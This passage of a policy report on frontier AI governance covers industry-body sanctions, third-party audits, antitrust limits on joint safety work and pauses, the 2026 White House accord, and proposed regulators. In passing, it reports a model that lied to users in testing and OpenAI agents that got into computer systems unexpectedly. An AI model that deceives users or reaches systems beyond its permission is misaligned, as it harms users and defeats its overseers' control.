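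In the earlier example of six developers, expulsion can hurt the body more than the firm. If members received only the public test results, an expelled firm would be better off. If they also received the confidential warnings worth 12, an expelled firm would lose only 2. But the five remaining firms would have to cover its share of the cost, so each would also lose 2, for a total of 10. They would lose still more if the expelled firm had been a good source of warnings.

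The FMF would also lose influence over any company it expelled, which might be the least careful of the developers with dangerous models. The threat of expulsion would work better if membership brought something a company could not easily replace, such as insurance or a government contract.

A referral to a regulator could hurt any developer if the regulator had the power to act, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom. American developers don't need a federal licence, but California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. The FMF could report a member that failed to publish one. It would have less to report if a member published a framework and then weakened it.

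For now, publicity is probably the sanction a leading developer has most reason to fear from an industry body. To use it, the body would need to know what its members were doing, and the FMF has no published way to check.

### What outside verification would need

Third-party auditors could supply that knowledge. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and whether its practices meet the relevant standards. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have relevant experience but also a stake in the proposal.

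Brundage and colleagues say an auditor would need access to the model's internals, information on how the company trained it and divides its computing power, records of decisions, and interviews with staff, as well as access to the finished model. With these, an auditor could check, for example, whether a company that promised to put more computing power into safety research had done so. The auditor would look at the whole company, because the danger may come from a model that staff use internally or from a manager who ignores a test result.

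Some of this information is too valuable to leave the company's offices. A few members of the audit team could read it there under a strict confidentiality agreement, as auditors already do in other industries. The auditors would then publish their conclusions and give the full report to the company's board.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. They recommend the lowest for all frontier AI. It matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, where auditors have more access, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels, so for some years auditors will be much better at catching careless companies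 than those determined to deceive them.

An audit can also go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions are no longer met. Automatic checks would cover what changes quickly, and auditors would return after a major release or a serious incident. They would review what changes more slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, less often.

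It is harder to keep auditors independent when the company they audit pays them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and wait for a period before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want other ways of paying for audits. The Center for AI Safety sees a wider conflict of interest, because Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80% of their shares, and researchers who hope for some of that money may hesitate to criticise the company.

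Companies have begun to promise audits voluntarily. Anthropic's policy calls for a third party to review, about once a year, whether the company followed its own procedures. The reviewer could confirm that a risk report came out on time and reached the board, but would not judge whether the risk was acceptable. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed an accord at the White House. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee.

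President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message as "police yourselves". The signatories include xAI and Nvidia, which are not in the FMF. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

Even a very good audit would not have prevented Anthropic's change of policy in February, because an auditor who checks a company against its own promises has to accept new ones when the company rewrites them. The auditor needs a standard that the company cannot change alone, which the FMF could write. The FMF could also arrange for the same auditors to visit all its members, so that each could learn whether its rivals were being careful without seeing their secrets.

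But the companies that control the FMF would then be setting the test and choosing the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate non-profit to oversee the auditors, modelled on the board that supervises the auditors of American public companies. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

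## Legal analysis: what competition law lets rivals do together

Competitors must agree with one another to share a standard or an auditor, and American judges have distrusted agreements between competitors for more than a century. Companies that agree not to compete can raise prices, or let their products get worse, without losing customers to one another. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, therefore prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce it. State attorneys general, rivals and customers can also sue, and a private party that wins normally collects three times its losses.

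### Two ways of judging an agreement

Courts treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, meaning illegal whatever their purpose. The usual examples are fixing prices, dividing up customers and restricting output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Two developers that shared a testing laboratory could argue that it saved money and gave customers more reliable models. If they instead agreed to charge the same price so that both could afford a laboratory, that purpose would not be a defence.

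Even under the rule of reason, safety is not automatically a defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that competitors cannot defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is unsafe. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a reason to doubt that courts may weigh safety benefits against harm to competition. Developers can still argue that a safer model is a better product, but that argument is weaker for safeguards that mainly protect people other than the model's users, such as those against biological weapons.

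### Sharing incidents and safety methods

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies these rules to frontier developers. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, wants more cooperation. The paper mainly covers direct dealings between companies, but much of its analysis also applies to industry bodies.

Felstead thinks sharing incident reports is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that a court would probably uphold it under the rule of reason. The risk comes from commercial details in the reports. For example, Google might send OpenAI a safety warning that a new model can break into bank networks. If Google adds that the model will go on sale in March at half the current price, that information could help the two companies avoid competing.

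Sending the information through a third party does not remove this risk. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit accusing Atlantic City casino hotels of fixing room rates through shared software, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The hotels had allegedly given the software private data on their prices and occupancy. An exchange run by the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) could face a similar claim if members used it to share their launch plans.

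In April, a reporter asked the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division about the developers' joint work to stop the copying of their models. He declined to discuss the case but said that the division monitors AI (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

Felstead sees similarly little risk in sharing safety methods or testing one another's models. Access to an unreleased model is riskier, because the tester may work out what its rival is about to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided this risk in 2025 by testing each other's public models. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), the two companies have since been negotiating a binding contract to test each other's commercial models without keeping each other's data.

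### Common standards

A common evaluation standard affects the market more directly, because customers or governments may reject a model that fails it. Felstead supports such standards because they raise the minimum level of safety and make results easier to compare. Courts generally judge them under the rule of reason.

But the companies that write a standard can write it to suit themselves. *The "Safety" Cartel*, published in the newsletter aicentral, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a rival's model can pass it. Suppose a standard required a $5 million study with human volunteers before every release. Google could easily afford it, but a start-up might have to cancel the release. The danger might justify the study anyway, but the start-up could reasonably ask who chose it and whether a cheaper test would do.

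### Refusing to deal with a nonmember

Felstead does not discuss boycotts, in which competitors agree not to deal with another company. In 1961 the Supreme Court heard a boycott case brought by a maker of gas burners that could not get the American Gas Association's seal of approval. The company alleged that its rivals had influenced the association's tests and that gas suppliers refused to serve homes using its burners. The Court ruled that such a boycott, if proved, would be illegal per se.

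In 1985 the Court was more lenient towards a buying cooperative of office-supply retailers that had expelled a member. It held that expulsion is automatically illegal only if the group has market power or controls something that companies need in order to compete.

The FMF's members include three of the largest sellers of cloud computing: Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If those three agreed not to rent computing power to any developer that refused to test its models, they could probably force a small developer to comply, but they would also risk a lawsuit much like the one over gas burners. Sharing confidential warnings only with members is legally safer, at least while nonmembers can compete without them.

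Project Glasswing has already raised a similar question. In this consortium, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. In April, ProMarket, a competition policy website, warned that the consortium must not become a front for a cartel and recommended asking the Justice Department for a formal view.

### Agreeing to delay a release

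An agreement to hold back a product restricts output, and courts usually condemn such restrictions outright. Felstead considers a scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers then pause work on similar models. The scheme has four versions.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
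|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause if a model fails | Considerable, because a court might condemn it outright |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer hires the same auditor and promises to pause if any developer's model fails | Substantial, though independent and objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason |
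| Legal requirement | Developers obey a law that makes them pause | None |

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had lied to users during testing. OpenAI made this decision on its own, so it raised no antitrust problem. If OpenAI had first asked Google to hold back a model too, it would have risked a lawsuit.

An industry body could help most with the two riskiest versions, because those versions assure a developer that its rivals will wait too. Felstead suggests defending a mutual auditor by comparing AI with industries that could not exist without some agreement between competitors. The leading example is a 1984 case about college football, in which the Supreme Court declined to condemn the colleges' agreement outright because a sports league needs common rules. The colleges still lost under the rule of reason, so developers could also lose even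 if a court accepted the comparison.

### What existing law protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, in force since 1984, requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures and to organisations that develop standards. Ventures and organisations that notify the antitrust agencies can also limit any damages to the plaintiff's actual losses, so a rival that lost $10 million could collect $10 million instead of $30 million.

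The Act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so Felstead expects it to protect much joint work on evaluations. However, it protects companies carrying out a contract, so an informal exchange between researchers might not qualify. It also excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product, so it probably does not cover an agreement to pause. When an organisation develops standards, the Act protects the organisation but not the companies taking part, and the organisation's procedures must be open and balance different interests. The FMF might struggle to show this balance because its board consists of its members' representatives.

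The other protections concern cybersecurity. In a 2014 statement that was still in effect in September 2026, the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement applies fairly well to a warning about a jailbreak, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that it does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

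The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further: it exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats or defences against them. But Congress let the Act lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025 and then revived it only temporarily, so a company relying on the exemption has to check that it is in force when it shares information.

Companies have also lost some guidance. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Under those guidelines, the agencies presumed that most collaborations were lawful if the companies together had no more than 20% of the market. Felstead thinks that limit would do little for frontier developers. The agencies asked for public comments in February 2026 and were still working on new guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt*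 (2026).

A company can describe its plans to the Justice Department and request a business review letter. The department may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to take a position. Even in a favourable letter, the department states only its present intention.

Felstead wants the agencies to issue new guidelines with a safe harbour for safety research, and to encourage developers to request these letters. He also proposes two changes to the law. Congress could extend the research Act to pauses that respond to a specific danger, if the process is transparent, time-limited and open to review. It could also exempt the sharing of information about frontier AI risks, as it did for information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted such an exemption, which would still let the agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

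### The waiver dispute of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on developers to slow the improvement of their models. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said his company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. He didn't think the three needed a waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

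Lehane was probably right about most conversations on threats and testing. But Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a joint decision to develop models more slowly as an agreement to restrict output, and that existing laws offer only partial protection.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, spoke on the same day as Lehane. He said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies were trying to protect themselves from new competitors. This was his personal opinion, but it was consistent with his earlier view of the market. In August he had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious", citing their almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A coordinated slowdown would reduce the number of those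 releases.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reported that he accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Cohere competes with these laboratories, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it is also the kind of company that a self-serving standard would hurt. A cartel requires an agreement to limit competition, and Gomez's objection is not evidence that the laboratories had made one.

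Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming than Ferguson. On 17 September he said the government was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance for AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern and said none had asked. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Neither agency appears to have issued new guidance on AI safety since then.

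In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of its panel of antitrust experts. Almost none of the experts wanted Congress to create an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Guidance would not stop private lawsuits, and one had already begun. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which the suit calls SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, citing the public support that the heads of the other three companies gave Amodei's proposal on the day he made it. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the subscribers object to "collective restraint", not to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

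The subscribers may struggle to prove their case. Publicly supporting an idea is not necessarily agreeing to carry it out, and they must also show that they lost something. The Legal 500 describes a recent case in which consumers claimed that Google's contracts had held back innovation in search engines. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. The AI subscribers would likewise need evidence that they would have had better models. But even a weak lawsuit costs money to defend, and only Congress could reliably protect companies from such suits by passing an exemption.

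### The European position

European competition law can apply even when companies have not made a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains, in a discussion of pricing software, that the European Commission can act against an exchange of information alone. Two developers that told each other their launch dates could therefore face action in Europe even if neither promised to change its date. The European Union does exempt some joint research, including research by competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25%.

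Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in September that she would invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to "pace the frontier". This was political encouragement, but the Commission does not appear to have explained how its competition rules would apply to a joint slowdown.

### The legal risk of punishing free riders

Antitrust law makes it safer for an industry body to share its work than to punish companies that don't contribute. The body faces little legal risk if it gives its warnings to everyone, but it then loses a members-only benefit that keeps companies paying.

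In the earlier example, all six developers stayed in the group only when the benefit was fairly large. But under the Supreme Court's 1985 ruling, exclusion is harder to defend the more important the withheld benefit is for competing. A benefit large enough to hold the group together may therefore also be large enough for an excluded company to win in court.

The FMF could lower this risk by publishing exactly what members must contribute, applying that requirement equally and admitting any developer that accepts it. It could also let a company answer accusations before expelling it. These steps would not help with a developer that prefers not to join.

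Other sanctions are legally safer. A company that decides alone to stop sharing information with a careless rival has not joined a boycott. Courts generally protect companies that petition the government together, so the FMF's members would run little antitrust risk if they asked a regulator to investigate a nonmember.

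## Proposals for covering developers that are not members

Antitrust law makes it risky for an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) to punish developers that don't join. The body can still offer them something useful, or its members can ask a government to compel them. The mildest proposals would give nonmembers some of what members produce, and the strictest would let a federal agency stop any developer from releasing a dangerous model.

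### Free access and the FMF's pilot

Nonmembers can already use anything the FMF publishes, and other organisations are adding to the free material. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the Appia Foundation plans to write open specifications that turn international standards into practical criteria, which outside assessors could use to check companies. Free access to published work does not weaken the reason to join the FMF, because nonmembers already have it.

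According to its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) plans a pilot that would open its confidential exchange to non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. It also wants to share some tools that would help the wider field but are too sensitive to publish. The FMF has not said which companies it would invite or what it would require of them in return, and it does not appear to have reported on the pilot since.

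The terms on which a group shares warnings with nonmembers affect whether firms stay, as the example of the six developers shows. When all six pay 10 for the test programme and receive members-only warnings worth 12, each is 22 better off, compared with 20 for a firm that leaves. If the group also sends nonmembers warnings worth 4, a firm that leaves is 24 better off. Leaving is therefore more profitable than staying whenever the free warnings are worth more than 2. The group could instead send nonmembers all the warnings for a fee, but the fee would have to be at least 10, the same as the dues, to remove the advantage of leaving.

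Nonmembers could share warnings instead of paying money. An engineer at xAI, for example, might discover a new jailbreak that the six members do not know about. The FMF could require everyone in the pilot to report serious flaws in their own models. But it has published no such rule for its members, so it would be asking more of outsiders than of the companies that run it.

Some warnings are worth sending to nonmembers for free. If a member learns that a trick for extracting advice on weapons works on a nonmember's model, the risk falls mostly on the public. Such warnings are probably rare, so few companies would give up their membership in the hope of receiving them for free. The example also leaves out other reasons to belong, such as a seat on the board and a say in what becomes standard practice.

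### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is also voluntary, but it contains promises about what each company will do. Two of the signatories are outside the FMF: SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and the chipmaker Nvidia. Two FMF members, Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign.

| Company | FMF member | Signed the accord | Planning the new standards body |
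|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| SpaceX (xAI), Nvidia | No | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Mistral | No | No | No |

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and one of the signatories, wrote much of the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reported that he began thinking about it the week before, at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. He pitched the idea at the dinner and then drafted the accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised to.

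The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance. CNA reports that the controls should stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly, as OpenAI's agents did.

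An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company must have any minimum standards to check. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors will report to a committee of the company's own board, according to Hindustan Times, so the public may never see their findings. Still, the dates make a broken promise easier to spot, because anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are from 1 January.

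The signatories also agreed to coordinate through the FMF, according to TNOnline's *EUA*. This gives the FMF a reason to work regularly with SpaceX and Nvidia, although there is no sign yet that either will receive its confidential warnings. Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chairman who had been suspicious of antitrust exemptions, is a vice-chair of the task force and attended the meeting. His presence may reassure the companies, but it does not protect them from private lawsuits.

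### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a permanent body to set common standards, and OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on one. The Straits Times reported that their model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organisation that polices American brokerage firms. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

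*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary by 李 of The Information's reporting, gives the fullest account of the plan. The authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and certify auditors.

The three companies had first wanted a federally backed body, and the White House drafted an executive order to create one. The plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more. Zuckerberg and Huang later signed the accord, which created no regulator.

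One news aggregator reported that the authority formally launched in October 2026, but none of the three companies appears to have announced this. OpenAI's statement of 15 September is still the best first-hand evidence, and it describes work in progress. In December the signatories decided to coordinate through the FMF, which also suggests that the authority was not yet running.

In September, the planners had not decided who could join or whether the authority would run tests itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some planners doubted it had the resources to keep up. They expected the first round of assessments to leave out Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download. Those companies could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough.

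The authority's enforcement powers are also unknown. Without any, it could show more clearly than the FMF that a developer had broken a rule, but could do no more than the FMF in response. One person who had worked with the FMF doubted that a new organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to answer public worries about a risk.

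The planners were considering well-known outsiders to run the authority, including Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, was a possible scientific adviser. She has the right expertise, but the authority would certify auditors, and METR might want to be one. The planners had not yet approached everyone they were considering.

### Audits and insurance that the law requires

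A government can also impose requirements on developers without making them join an industry body. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. It is the first state to do so.

The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would require independent verification. Tam describes several bipartisan proposals that together include audits, tests before release and ways to shut down a dangerous system. None of these proposals has become law.

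A federal law could also replace the state laws. OpenAI proposed in June that Congress adopt the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws and stop states from setting their own requirements, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If Congress did so but left out the audits, the first audit under Illinois's law might never take place.

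Compulsory insurance would give developers a financial reason to take precautions. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion could spend $20 million a year to cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. This would prevent an average of $50 million of harm a year. But the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so the precaution would save it only $5 million a year on average, less than the precaution costs. If the law required the developer to buy full cover at a premium equal to the average yearly loss, the precaution would cut its premium from $100 million to $50 million, saving it more than the $20 million it spent.

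This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. If it can't, the developer pays the same premium either way and may become less careful, because the insurer will pay for the damage. Trout lists the ways insurers deal with this, such as inspecting customers, refusing to cover careless ones and making them bear part of any loss. But critics of this approach have found cases in which insurers charged too little to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

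Trout therefore recommends a law that covers only catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. The law would encourage a few major developers to use one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual company that they own together. A single insurer would not have to compete for customers by lowering its standards. The law would also stop a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary.

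A mutual insurer would give developers a reason to watch one another, since they would all pay for a disaster at any one of them. It could also require its customers to join a safety body, as the nuclear operators' insurer does. Membership would then be hard to refuse even if no law required it.

Setting the price is the hardest part. Insurers learn the cost of car accidents from millions of claims, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. An insurer that set the chance of disaster ten times too low would charge a tenth of the right premium. In the example, the precaution would again save the developer only $5 million. An insurer could partly make up for such errors by requiring particular precautions instead of relying on price.

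### How the law makes brokers join FINRA

A law can also make membership compulsory. Under the Securities Exchange Act, almost every firm that trades securities for the public must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and join an approved association. In practice, FINRA is the only association most brokers can join. A broker that FINRA expels therefore loses most of its business, whereas a developer that the FMF expelled could keep selling its models.

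In 1938 Congress allowed brokers to form associations under the SEC's supervision but did not require them to join. Instead, it let the associations reserve a large benefit for members by barring them from giving nonmembers the discounts that dealers gave one another. Without Congress's permission, that ban might have looked like an illegal boycott. From the 1960s, the SEC directly supervised firms that did not join. Congress ended that option in 1983 and required them to join.

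The SEC also limits FINRA's use of this power by reviewing its rules and hearing appeals from firms it punishes. Those firms can then appeal to a federal court. Such supervision can protect a private body from antitrust law. In a 1975 case against FINRA's predecessor, the Supreme Court held that the SEC's authority shielded some restrictions on the sale of mutual funds.

Compulsory membership does not guarantee good supervision. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without uncovering his fraud. Madoff had once served on the predecessor's board.

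The planned Standards Authority would copy only the private part of this arrangement. Developers could decline to join and still keep their customers, and no agency would check whether the Authority's rules were fair to competitors.

### Hassabis's plan for a condition of sale

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body with more of FINRA's powers. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he calls for the United States to create a standards body under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need to pay for top researchers and large amounts of computing power. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he said that most of its board members should be independent.

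The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. A model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether the public could download it. Weaker models, such as those from many start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

At first, developers would voluntarily share frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the models for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and for signs of deception. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret. Once the process proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy it in the American market.

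In the voluntary stage, a developer could hand over a model the day before release and still comply, because "up to 30 days" is a maximum. Even 30 days is too short for many studies with human volunteers, so the body would depend heavily on quick tests. Developers with something to hide could also stay out, and the body might then overestimate how well its methods work, having tried them only on cooperative companies. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the process is ready to become compulsory.

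Hassabis expects companies to want the frontier label for its prestige. That prestige might attract a start-up looking for investors, but OpenAI does not need a label to show that its models are powerful.

Developers had a stronger reason to want a predictable process. In June the government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. The company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 at launch, hoping to avoid the same treatment. After that, a known test with a 30-day limit could look attractive even to a company that dislikes regulation.

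Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger becomes serious enough. A purely private body that tried this would run a serious antitrust risk, so this part of his plan depends heavily on the government.

Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026 and told Axios that the Trump administration had responded positively. Within about ten weeks, the White House's own plan for a public-private regulator had stalled.

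### An agency that can block a release

Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called in June for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if companies make them badly. Anthropic had previously supported laws requiring developers to disclose information, but Amodei now thought the risks were clear enough to justify compulsory testing.

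According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the agency Amodei proposes could block models from the start, whereas Hassabis would begin with voluntary review. OpenAI's June proposal gives the government less power than either. It would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as an evaluator but would not let it stop a release.

An agency would not depend on membership, because its rules would apply to every developer the law covers. Its main drawback is delay. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that there would be long queues for models and that China would not adopt the same rules, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

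Models could queue for testing. If developers submitted six models a month and the agency could test only four, 24 models would be waiting after a year, and a new arrival would wait six months. But this is a reason to give the agency enough staff and have it test only the most capable models. Fortune also points out that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

Amodei has since accepted much weaker arrangements. By September his company was planning a standards body without government oversight, and he had signed the accord. He said at the White House that how to deal with the risks was "still under discussion".

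### Which developers each proposal would reach

These proposals can be judged by whether they would cover four kinds of developer: a small entrant, a company that lets anyone download its models, a Chinese laboratory and a leading firm that refuses to take part.

| Proposal | Small entrant | Open-model developer | Chinese laboratory | Leading firm that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free published work | Can use it | Can use it | Can use it | Can ignore it |
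| FMF pilot | Not in the first group | Possible | Unlikely | Can decline |
| White House accord | None signed | Nvidia signed, Mistral did not | None signed | Can decline |
| Standards Authority | Undecided | Mostly outside the first round | Undecided | Probably can decline |
| Illinois audits | Exempt if small enough | Covered if large | Hard to enforce | Must comply |
| Compulsory insurance | Probably exempt | Covered if a major developer | Only if it does business in the US | Must buy cover |
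| Hassabis's body, once compulsory | Exempt below the threshold | Covered | Covered in the US market | Cannot release in the US |
| Amodei's agency | Probably exempt below the frontier | Covered | Covered in the US market | Agency can block release |

### Small entrants and the cost of the rules

Cohere's complaint about a cartel of the largest laboratories deserves an answer, because fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If tests and audits cost $10 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a developer earning $50 billion and 20% for a start-up earning $50 million. A delayed release also does more harm to a company with only one product.

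Hassabis proposes exempting models below the frontier. This would protect most start-ups, but a small company that built an unusually capable model would face the same process as Google. The body could reduce the burden by running the tests itself and charging fees in proportion to revenue. It should not exempt the company entirely, because the size of the developer does not make a dangerous model safer.

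An entrant might have to buy cover from the mutual insurer, which its rivals own. Those rivals could overcharge it or demand details of its plans. A regulator could require the insurer to offer everyone the same terms and to keep customers' information from its owners.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. If the model turns out to be flawed, the developer can correct the next one, but people can keep using the flawed version. A warning through the FMF's exchange is therefore much more useful before release. Users can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards, so testers need to find out what the model can do without them.

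This makes a common standard difficult. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can argue that filters and monitoring make a dangerous ability acceptable. A developer of open models cannot rely on those controls, so a standard that judges danger fairly may still block many more open models than closed ones. Open-model developers have reason to be wary when three companies that earn much of their AI revenue from closed models write the rules.

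Open-model developers have been organising separately. In July, more than 30 companies joined the Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance. *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* (Uko, 2026) notes that those three companies are not members. If the Standards Authority leaves most open-model developers out of its first round, the two groups may end up with different standards, and a company could choose whichever suits it.

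Hassabis would give open-source representatives seats on the board. He told Axios that within 18 months open models could have dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and nuclear weapons that no government could control. He added that the leading companies' closed models would also be dangerous. Leaving open models out of the first round may make the authority easier to launch, but it delays testing of the models that most need it before release.

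### Chinese laboratories and the reach of American rules

An American law can stop a Chinese company from selling a model in the United States, but not from publishing the model's weights in China. The law could also forbid American cloud companies to host a model that had not passed a safety evaluation, which would keep it from many ordinary users. But an attacker could still download the weights and run the model on their own computers.

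Sacks's warning about China therefore has some merit, but it applies less to Hassabis's plan, which would put foreign models through the same test in the American market. A Chinese developer would not gain American customers by skipping the test, though it could gain customers elsewhere while American companies waited for approval.

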